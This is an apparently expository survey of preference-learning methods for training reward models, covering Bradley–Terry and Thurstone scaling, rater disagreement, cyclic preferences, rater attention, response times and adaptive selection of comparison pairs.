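B is nobody's first choice in group X but is the first choice of half the raters in group Y. If each rater judges one pair anonymously, no amount of data will distinguish the groups. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, report a proof that identifying rater types from anonymous data requires rankings of three or more answers. Linking several choices to the same rater would also help, because anyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C in group X but C over B in group Y.

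*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about raters, reward-model training cannot reliably estimate how much the gap between two answers' scores varies from person to person. The same is true of any other method that minimises an average loss. A developer who wants this estimate must therefore record who gave each label or make further assumptions.

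### Giving each answer a dispersion

Siththaranjan and colleagues take the second route, and their method brings back Thurstone's Case III. Their network gives each answer a position $\mu$ and a dispersion $s$. If a rater chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right).$$

A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced values, which can represent two camps as two peaks.

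The researchers tested both on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt. They then tested the trained models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with a safe answer and a harmful one.

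| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Position and dispersion, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Position and dispersion, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
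| Ten values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution. It penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. With average scores, both new models were worse than Bradley–Terry at resisting jailbreaks, so the improvement came from the cautious score, which a dispersion makes possible. Using it lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. A cautious score would also mark down a joke that half the raters love, which may not be what the developer wants. When the developer knows which criterion each label used, training a separate model for each criterion is simpler.

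### Modelling the raters

If the dataset records who gave each label, the model can include the rater. The simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey of RLHF, gives rater $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$:

$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

A careful rater has a large $\beta$, and someone who clicks at random has a $\beta$ of zero. Pooling their choices can make a good scale look wrong. Suppose A, B and C are spaced one point apart, with A highest, and half the raters have a $\beta$ of 2 while the other half click at random. The pooled choices favour A over B 69 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. From these figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that raters will choose A over C 83 per cent of the time, but only 74 per cent do. The misfit comes entirely from the random clicking, because the attentive raters all follow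 one scale exactly.

Reliability can't account for raters who want different things, because everyone with a positive $\beta$ has the same order of preference. Personalised models therefore let the weights on an answer's features vary between people:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid v) = \sigma\big(v^\top \Theta\,[\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $v$ describes the rater, $\phi$ lists the answer's features, and the matrix $\Theta$ turns the description into weights. One rater's weight on length can then be positive and another's negative. Developers usually restrict $\Theta$ to a few patterns of taste, because otherwise it has a separate number for every combination of rater trait and feature. They also need to know something about each rater. Finally, they must decide whose score to use when training a system that will serve everybody. Liu and colleagues consider this decision the central difficulty,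 and their options include an average, a subgroup's preferences and a robust compromise.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) postpone the decision about how to weight teachers who disagree. They fit a separate reward model $\hat r_j$ to each known teacher, then train many systems, each to maximise a different weighted sum $\sum_j w_j \hat r_j$. Each person can later pick the system that suits them. In simulated control tasks, such as running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer, this method came closer to matching a system trained on the true rewards than the other methods they tried. The drawbacks are that each reward model learns only from its own teacher's labels, and the developer has to train many systems. The tasks didn't involve language, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for raters of AI answers.

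### Several numbers for each answer

The General Preference Model allows cycles without any information about raters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer $k$ pairs of numbers, $(p, q)$, in place of one score. The log odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 are then

$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l\,(p_{1l}\,q_{2l} - q_{1l}\,p_{2l}),$$

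where the weights $\lambda_l$ depend on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $s$, so the probabilities of the two choices always add up to one. If $k$ is 1 and every answer has the same $q$, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

When each answer is represented by one pair of numbers, it can be pictured as a point on a circle. The log odds of one answer beating another are $\lambda$ times the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. If the three laptop answers A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the log odds are 0.69 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, which reproduces the two-to-one splits.

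With enough pairs of numbers, the model can reproduce any set of proportions, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence for it, and it must be tested on new pairs of items. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) develop a similar extension of the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models for statisticians, and limit its flexibility by assuming that a few dimensions explain most of the choices.

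The extra numbers take little computation. A language model that processes both answers together can also represent cycles, but it has to run 124,750 times to compare every pair among 500 answers. The General Preference Model processes each answer once, so it runs 500 times and then compares the pairs with simple arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues first tested their model on cycles they had constructed from an existing dataset, for instance by making honesty beat helpfulness, helpfulness beat instruction-following, and instruction-following beat honesty. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry got between 50 and 63 per cent right. No single set of scores can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry was mostly close to the best it could do. The test confirms that the new model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that raters' preferences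 contain them.

On RewardBench, the model raised the average from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results from four choices of $k$, though every choice beat Bradley–Terry. The gains are weak evidence that preferences contain cycles, because a single score per answer is enough to pick the better of two. They may come from how the extra numbers affect training.

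Later work builds on the same formula. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the $k$ terms separate when training the AI system, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that forms an order and a part that forms cycles.

### Looking for a system that no other beats

If answers can form a cycle, no answer is best, and a developer needs another goal for training. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two AI systems that answer the same prompts. It looks for a system $\pi^*$ that raters choose at least half the time against any rival:

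$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

In the laptop example, a system that always gives answer A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A system that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the solution. Nash learning offers nothing new when a single scale fits, because the highest-scoring answer already satisfies the condition.

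The goal can also change the outcome when there is no cycle. In the earlier table of utilities, A beats both B and C, so the Nash solution always gives A, whereas Bradley–Terry scores put B first. A also has the highest average utility, but only because the majority cares so much about it. The Nash solution would still be A if the 60 per cent barely preferred it and everyone else hated it, so Nash learning protects a minority no better than a majority vote does.

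Developers usually approximate the solution by self-play. In each round, the current system writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes the winning answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their version, the average of the systems from every round approaches the solution, but halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer algorithm whose final system converges without averaging.

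Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with two self-play algorithms, the existing SPPO and their own GPO. They used either Bradley–Terry or the General Preference Model to make the comparisons. GPT-4-turbo then judged the chatbot's answers against its own on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table gives the win rates after three rounds, with Bradley–Terry first in each cell.

| Size of preference model, algorithm | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Change in answer length |
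|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | +17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | +20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | +22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | +65% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the new model wins every time. But the new model also led to much longer answers, which language models tend to favour when they act as judges. After the benchmark's correction for length, Bradley–Terry was ahead in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. On this evidence, allowing cycles probably did not improve the final chatbot.

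### The case for keeping one scale

A single score can rank answers against the majority's wishes, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting labels removes much of this problem, which would help explain why RLHF works so well. Most pairs have only one label, so each answer either wins or loses a comparison outright. An answer that wins all its comparisons has the most wins, and the reward model gives it the highest score. When developers collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the table of utilities, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first, as the majority wants.

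The argument for single labels is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the winner in the labels, not the winner among raters as a whole. If a different random rater from that table judges each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, and so does B. The labels form a cycle 24 per cent of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so if the same kind of choice recurs across thousands of them, the single labels add up to proportions again and B's higher win rate gives it the advantage.

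Majority voting avoids this, but it needs more labels. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, a vote among five raters would still go against A about a third of the time. Voting also treats a 51 per cent majority like a unanimous one. When the votes rank the answers without contradiction, training can always improve the fit by pushing the scores further apart, so the score gaps that RLHF relies on no longer reflect how strongly raters agree. Xiao and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF fails a fairness condition they call group preference matching, which concerns how well the system's mix of answers represents different groups of raters.

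Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical defence in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They kept the Bradley–Terry model and cleaned the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, and human annotators checked a small share under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify facts and language models to run code. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on these checked pairs alone. They kept a pair from the rest of the pool only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a panel of language models or their best reward model so far. About 26 million pairs remained.

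The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. In a smaller test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved a starting model by 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model.

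These gains are much larger than the General Preference Model's at the same size. On RewardBench, that model scored 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. An earlier Skywork model of the same size, trained on what appears to be the same collection of 80,000 pairs, had already scored 93.1, and the new Skywork model scored 96.4. The researchers also found that, among several 27-billion-parameter reward models, the variants with altered loss functions did worse on average than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

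Skywork's cleaning removes evidence that raters' preferences don't fit one scale, so the method doesn't show that they do. The gold model gives each answer one score, so the labels that agree with it can't form a cycle. If a minority of raters consistently preferred a different kind of answer, the filter would tend to discard or reverse their labels along with the mistakes. That does little harm when one answer is factually wrong, but it matters more for tone or humour. The best Skywork model scored 97.8 per cent on RewardBench, but predicted 79.8 per cent of choices on a benchmark of real human preferences. Some of the choices it missed may be ones on which two people would disagree, and no single score could predict both people's choices.

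## When a near-even split means a hard comparison

Raters can also split almost evenly when they all want the same thing and one answer is much better. Suppose two long answers explain how to take a medicine, and one gives the wrong dose near the end. A tenth of raters notice and choose the other answer. The rest can't tell which is better and pick at random, so the correct answer wins 55 per cent of the time. Two accurate answers, one of them slightly better worded, could produce the same split. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model would put the two answers 0.2 points apart.

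Xing says the first pair is hard to compare because the difference between the answers is hidden, while the second is hard because the answers are close in quality. Hidden differences matter more for safety, because developers want raters to catch a fluent answer that misleads in one detail.

### Difficult answers and difficult pairs

Thurstone's Case III gives each item its own dispersion, and Thurstone expected an ambiguous item to have a large one. A large dispersion moves every comparison involving that item closer to an even split. This suits a rambling answer, which is hard to judge against any other.

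The wrong dose creates a different kind of difficulty. A rater can easily spot the error when the other answer gives the right dose in its first line, but can easily miss it when the other answer never mentions a dose. The difficulty depends on both answers, so no single number attached to one of them can describe it.

Thurstone's full equation allows some pairs to be harder to compare than others, because the two impressions in each pair can have their own correlation. When the impressions rise and fall together, the difference between them varies little, so even a small average difference produces a clear preference. But separate correlations leave too many unknowns to solve for, so Thurstone did without them.

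### Attention as a multiplier

Xing's model puts the difficulty of a pair into one multiplier:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\ell$ is the log odds of choosing the first answer over the second. The true difference, $\Delta$, is how much better the first answer would seem to a rater who had taken in everything relevant. Attention, $\beta$, is zero or positive and determines how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default bias, $\eta$, covers influences such as an answer's position on the screen or a familiar format. $\Delta$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ can all vary from pair to pair. If there is no bias and attention is the same for every pair, the model reduces to a rescaled Bradley–Terry model.

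The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of processing information. In that theory $\beta$ is one divided by this effort, so differences that are harder to check influence the choice less. Xing derives the formula exactly for one special case and elsewhere adopts it as a simplification.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias. The number $\varepsilon$ is small, and it equals 0.4 in the last two columns.

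| Choice | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Raters' choices | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | 88% | 75% |

These are the percentages from the earlier example of a reversed ranking, now with a cause. To find the fitted scores, set C's score to zero and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. If every pair has the same number of judgements, each answer's predicted wins must again equal its actual wins. When log odds are small, each probability is about one half plus a quarter of the log odds, so the log odds must balance in the same way:

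$$(r_A - r_B) + r_A = \varepsilon + \varepsilon, \qquad (r_B - r_A) + r_B = -\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon.$$

The solution is $r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, which ranks B first although A is the best answer. The comparison with C raises B's reward a lot, because raters easily saw that B was better. A's advantage over C is twice as large but raises A's reward only a little, because raters mostly missed it.

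Giving each answer its own dispersion would not fix this. In Thurstone's law, the distance between two items is $x$ times the spread of the difference between their impressions. For the three distances to add up here, the spread for A and C would have to equal the spread for A and B plus five times the spread for B and C. When impressions are independent, as in Case III, the spread for A and C cannot exceed the sum of the other two, so no positions and dispersions fit this pattern. Allowing a separate correlation for each pair makes a fit possible. If all dispersions are equal, correlations of 0.75 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.99 for B and C reproduce the pattern from the true values.

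A single scale can also fit the comparisons perfectly and still be wrong about value. Suppose attention is the same for every pair, and a confident tone adds a fixed amount to an answer's log odds. The log odds then sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, as Bradley–Terry requires, but the scores measure value and tone together. If the better answer leads by 1 in true value, attention is 0.5 and the worse answer's tone is worth 0.8, the log odds for the better answer are 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3. Most raters then choose the worse answer, and a test for cycles would not detect the error.

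### Why more labels don't help

Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, which is a log odds of 0.4. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters see it | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but raters mostly miss it | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but looks better | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |

More labels would measure the 0.4 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct. Xing proves that the same is true of whole sets of answers. For any assumed true values and attention, some set of biases reproduces the choices exactly. If there is no bias, the majority's choices give the right order, but the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. Models that allow cycles have the same problem, since they learn what raters choose, not what they would choose with full attention.

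Low attention also makes each label less informative. The Fisher information in one label about the true difference, which measures how much the label is expected to narrow the estimate, is

$$\beta^2 q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability of choosing the first answer. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest at an even split, which is why statisticians usually regard near-even pairs as the most informative. But cutting attention to a tenth leaves a hundredth of the information. The shift in the raters' choices becomes ten times smaller, and detecting a shift a tenth the size takes a hundred times as many labels.

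For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether A is one point better or one point worse than B, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels when $\beta$ is 1 and at least 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The bound is optimistic, and a majority vote would need about 1,100 labels when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is zero, the labels look like fair coin tosses, so no number of them is enough. A rule that selects near-even pairs could use many of its labels on such cases.

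### Reward models that output a variance

Some reward models, including Siththaranjan and colleagues' network, give each answer a dispersion as well as a position. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes another, which outputs the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), Fang, Han and colleagues found that such a model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry when trained only on pairs. Its dispersions were strongly correlated with its scores, so they added little information.

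They blame the fact that the choice probabilities stay the same if you double every position and dispersion, or add a constant to every position. This can't be the whole explanation, because Thurstone's choice of a zero and a unit rules out both changes. The small number of judgements per pair may matter more.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to label each answer bad, normal or good, which records whether it passes a lower and an upper threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that passes the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent of the time has a position of 1 and a dispersion of 1. If it passes the lower one only 69 per cent of the time and the upper one still 50 per cent, its position remains 1 but its dispersion is 2.

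They tested this on several datasets, including MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of AI answers. The table gives the accuracy of small Llama reward models trained on MultiPref. The last row uses threshold labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
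| Position and dispersion | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Position and dispersion, with thresholds | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The large gain on RewardBench may come from the strong language model's assessment of each answer, which the Bradley–Terry model did not have, rather than from the dispersions. Bradley–Terry did slightly better on human preferences, although the threshold method did better on PPE-P with another training set, HelpSteer3.

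These models also give each answer a single dispersion, so they can't represent a mistake that is obvious in one pair and hidden in another. A mistake that everyone missed wouldn't produce a large dispersion either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a narrow spread of predicted ratings as a sign of confidence, but a fluent answer with an unnoticed error could have a high rating and a narrow spread.

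### Response times

People usually take longer to decide when two options are close, so the time a rater takes might add something that the choice leaves out. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed $\mu$, and the person decides when the total reaches $a$ or $-a$. A cautious person has a larger $a$. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use these formulas for the choice and the average decision time:

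$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\mu}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a\tanh(a\mu)}{\mu}$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a score difference of $2a\mu$. The second, for the average time, provides the extra information. If $a$ is 1, raising $\mu$ from 2 to 3 increases the choice probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, but it cuts the average time by about a third. With the same $a$, coding each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time gives $\mu$.

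Using response times helps most when raters nearly always agree. For pairs with a $\mu$ of 2, Sawarni and colleagues' results imply that it reduces the judgements needed by a factor of about seven. For pairs that split 55 to 45, the saving is less than 1 per cent.

Times may also fail to tell a close pair from a hidden difference. Suppose that attention multiplies the drift, so that a large difference which raters barely notice produces as little evidence as a small one:

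| Situation | True difference | Attention | Caution $a$ | Choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nearly equal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Large difference, mostly hidden | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Large difference, hasty rater | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |

The time picks out the hasty rater, which is useful, but the first two rows are identical.

Xing is more hopeful, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while each choice carried almost none. But larger differences in angle were also easier to see, so the experiment couldn't show whether response times reveal large differences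 that are hard to see.

Response times might help more when raters want different things. In the earlier example, where half the raters think B is worth 3 more than A and half think it is worth 1 less, those who prefer B should tend to decide faster. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can recover the average preference of anonymous raters who each make one choice, provided all are equally cautious. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the individuals' preferences, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.993 to 0.994 that Bradley–Terry reached.

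Response times are harder to interpret when people have to read the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time spent taking in the options may depend on the text, and their tests, including one on AI-generated images, used simulated times. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, and annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. One of the quick annotators was a professional reader, so speed didn't necessarily mean haste or a strong preference. The simple drift-diffusion model also predicts times that are too long when options are close in value, according to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015).

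The most direct test on AI answers found no benefit from using real response times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, ranked each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained reward models to give faster choices larger score gaps. With simulated times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. With real times from MultiPref's 227 crowdworkers, it performed poorly. The annotators had to report how strong each preference was and justify it, which may have obscured the time they took to decide.

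### Reading, confidence and help

Recording what raters read measures their attention more directly. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred 1,000 pairs of AI answers so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. They often skipped the ends of answers, especially of those they rejected, so they might never see a wrong dose in the last paragraph. Pairs of raters who disagreed read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and went back and forth between the answers more often, but they read about the same share of the words. If raters split evenly without reading the crucial sentence, a developer has good reason to suspect that the answers differ in a way the raters missed. Even raters who read the sentence may not have noticed that it was wrong.

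Developers could also ask raters how sure they are, but the available evidence on AI answers mostly concerns how strongly raters prefer one answer, which is not quite the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Choices marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better". When Kaufmann and colleagues used stated strength in place of response times, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement is just another way of expressing the observed split. Asking about confidence also doesn't help when a rater misses an error, because the rater then has no reason to feel unsure.

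Giving raters more time or help is more promising, because it changes attention instead of trying to infer it. If help raises attention from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ and leaves the bias alone, the log odds change by

$$\ell_2 - \ell_1 = (\beta_2 - \beta_1)\Delta.$$

The direction of the change then shows which answer is better, even if nobody knows the attention or the bias. If the split between the two medical answers goes from 55–45 to 90–10 when raters have a reference book, the answers differ much more than the original split suggested. If the split doesn't change, either the answers are close or the book didn't help raters judge the difference between them.

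Xing leaves experiments on time, information and AI assistance to future work. The Skywork project offers indirect evidence from people judging AI answers. Their labels were much more useful under a strict protocol that gave them search engines and other tools, but the protocol changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to attention alone. AI assistance would also need care. An assistant that points out the flaws in only one answer changes the raters' bias as well as their attention, so the shift in their choices would no longer show which answer is better.

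## Choosing informative pairs in psychophysics

If raters take in everything relevant, an even split means that two items are close. Pairs still differ in how much information they give about the scale. Thurstone allowed for this in 1927, pointing out that proportions of 99 and 55 per cent are not equally reliable evidence of the distance between items.

A proportion of 55 per cent gives a more precise estimate of the distance between two stimuli than a proportion of 99 per cent, even though its standard error is larger. After 100 judgements, the standard error is 5 percentage points for the 55 per cent and 1 point for the 99 per cent. But the experimenter has to convert proportions into distances, and near the top of the normal table a small change in the proportion makes a large change in the distance. One standard error either way covers distances from 0 to 0.25 for the 55 per cent, and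 from 2.05 to infinity for the 99 per cent.

Thurstone therefore weighted each pair when fitting the scale. If every pair has the same number of judgements, the weight is

$$w = \frac{Z^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the proportion and $Z$ is the height of the normal curve at the matching point. The 55 per cent counts almost nine times as much as the 99. Throwing out near-unanimous pairs, as he did in the nationality study, was a cruder way of doing the same thing.

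These weights discounted weak evidence after Thurstone had collected it. Later researchers used the same idea to avoid collecting it.

### What one judgement is worth

In the Bradley–Terry model, one judgement gives Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the distance between the two items, which is the earlier formula with attention set to 1.

| Split | Thurstone's weight | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
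| 70–30 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90–10 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 99–1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The columns are in different units, so only the fall within each column matters. The fall is steeper for Bradley–Terry because the logistic scale puts the items in lopsided pairs further apart, which magnifies small errors in the proportion. Under Bradley–Terry, an experimenter needs 278 judgements of a 90–10 pair to measure the distance between its items as precisely as 100 judgements would for an even pair.

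Moderately lopsided pairs are worth showing as well as close ones, and only near-certain pairs are a waste. The formula measures how much a judgement reveals about the distance within that pair, but a scale must also be accurate over long distances. Suppose A, B and C lie in that order, with one point between neighbours, and an experimenter has 200 judgements to estimate the distance from A to C. Comparing A with C directly gives a standard error of 0.22. Splitting the judgements between A–B and B–C gives 0.32, because the errors in the two steps add up. If A and C are four points apart, with B halfway, going through B is better (0.44 against 0.53). The two methods break even when A and C are about 3.3 points apart, where judges would choose A over C 97 per cent of the time.

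### Neighbours, sorting and tournaments

Comparing every item with every other takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements for a single pass, or 19,900 for 200 items. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, mention a common view that reliable results need at least 15 passes. Fifteen passes over 200 items would take about 415 hours at five seconds a judgement, and large real datasets barely reach one pass.

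In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone had judges rank the whole series, then worked out from their rankings how often each item came above each other item. This is much less laborious than judging every pair, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, so the experimenter can't see whether individual judges contradict themselves.

An experimenter who already knows roughly how the items rank can compare each one only with its neighbours. Usually nobody knows the ranking in advance, and sorting methods build it during the experiment. In one method, a judge compares each new item with the middle item in the current order, then with the middle item of the upper or lower half, and so on until only one position is left. With 1,000 items, placing each new one takes about ten comparisons. If the judge makes a mistake at the start, the item goes into the wrong half, and later comparisons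 within that half cannot correct the error.

A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, eliminates no items, so an unlucky loss matters less. The first round pairs items at random, and the winner of each pair gets a point. Each later round pairs items that have the same or nearly the same number of points.

### Expected information gain

Instead of using these rules of thumb, a program can calculate, before each judgement, how much the answer is likely to change the estimated scale for each pair it might show next. Suppose an experimenter thinks A is equally likely to be one point above B or one point below it. Judging this pair gives 0.16 bits of information on average. If C is equally likely to be three or five points above D, the experimenter is just as unsure about the distance, but a judgement gives only 0.013 bits on average, because C will almost certainly be judged higher either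 way.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues' method, ASAP, assumes Case V and uses a normal distribution to describe what the experimenter knows about each item's score. All the items start with the same distribution, centred on zero. The width of each distribution measures the experimenter's uncertainty about the score, not the item's discriminal dispersion, and it shrinks as judgements come in.

After each batch of judgements, ASAP re-estimates every item's distribution from all the judgements so far. Many earlier methods updated only the two items just compared, which is faster but ignores what the result implies about other items. If item B beats a strong item, for example, any item that beat B earlier should move up too.

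ASAP then takes a possible next pair, $i$ and $j$, and calculates what the distributions would look like if $i$ won and what they would look like if $j$ won. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, measures how far each of these outcomes would move the distributions from where they are now. The expected gain is the average of the two movements, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

$$I_{ij} = P(i \succ j)\,D_{i\text{ wins}} + P(j \succ i)\,D_{j\text{ wins}}$$

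ASAP mostly skips this calculation for pairs with a near-certain winner, which cuts computation by up to 80 per cent without changing accuracy.

Always showing the single pair with the largest expected gain gave some items far more comparisons than others, and the results suffered as the experiment went on. ASAP therefore picks a batch of pairs at once. It treats each item as a point and each pair as a line of length $1/I_{ij}$, so pairs with a larger expected gain $I_{ij}$ have shorter lines. It then chooses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of $n-1$ lines that connects all $n$ points with the smallest total length. Every item appears in at least one pair, and several judges can work through the batch at the same time.

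Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated experiments and counted the judgements each method needed to bring its typical error down to 0.15, on a scale where the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. With 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 judgements and the next-best method needed 10,550. With 20 items, at five seconds a judgement, ASAP would take 40 minutes and the next-best method 120 minutes.

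The simulated judges followed the model that ASAP assumes, which favours it. But ASAP also had the lowest error when the researchers sampled answers in the proportions that people had chosen each image or video in a pair. A bigger limitation is that the tests compared ASAP only with other selection rules. The results show that ASAP is better than a Swiss tournament, but not how many fewer comparisons it needs than random pairing.

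Methods based on information gain estimated the items' scores, and so the distances between them, more accurately than sorting methods and Swiss tournaments did, but they were not clearly better at putting the items in the right order.

The benefit also depends on how much the items' scores vary. ASAP mostly compared neighbouring items when the simulated scores spanned a range of 5 or 20 points, but compared every pair about equally often when they all lay within one point. In that narrow range, judges would have split only about 76–24 even between the best and worst items, so no pair was much more informative than any other.

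*D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* describes a related method for school examinations. It chooses a D-optimal set of pairs, one that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and so reduces the joint uncertainty about all the scores. In simulations, it gave similar results to judging every pair with far fewer comparisons, though judging every pair is a weak baseline. These methods treat each item's score as a separate unknown, whereas selection rules for reward models can also use features of the answers.

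### How matching inflates reliability

Schools have tried adaptive selection on a large scale, with teachers comparing pieces of work instead of marking them. Choosing pairs at random makes this slow. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which each piece of work needed at least 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 37 to reach 0.90. Alastair Pollitt, who designed adaptive comparative judgement, claimed reliabilities of 0.94 or more after about 13 comparisons per piece.

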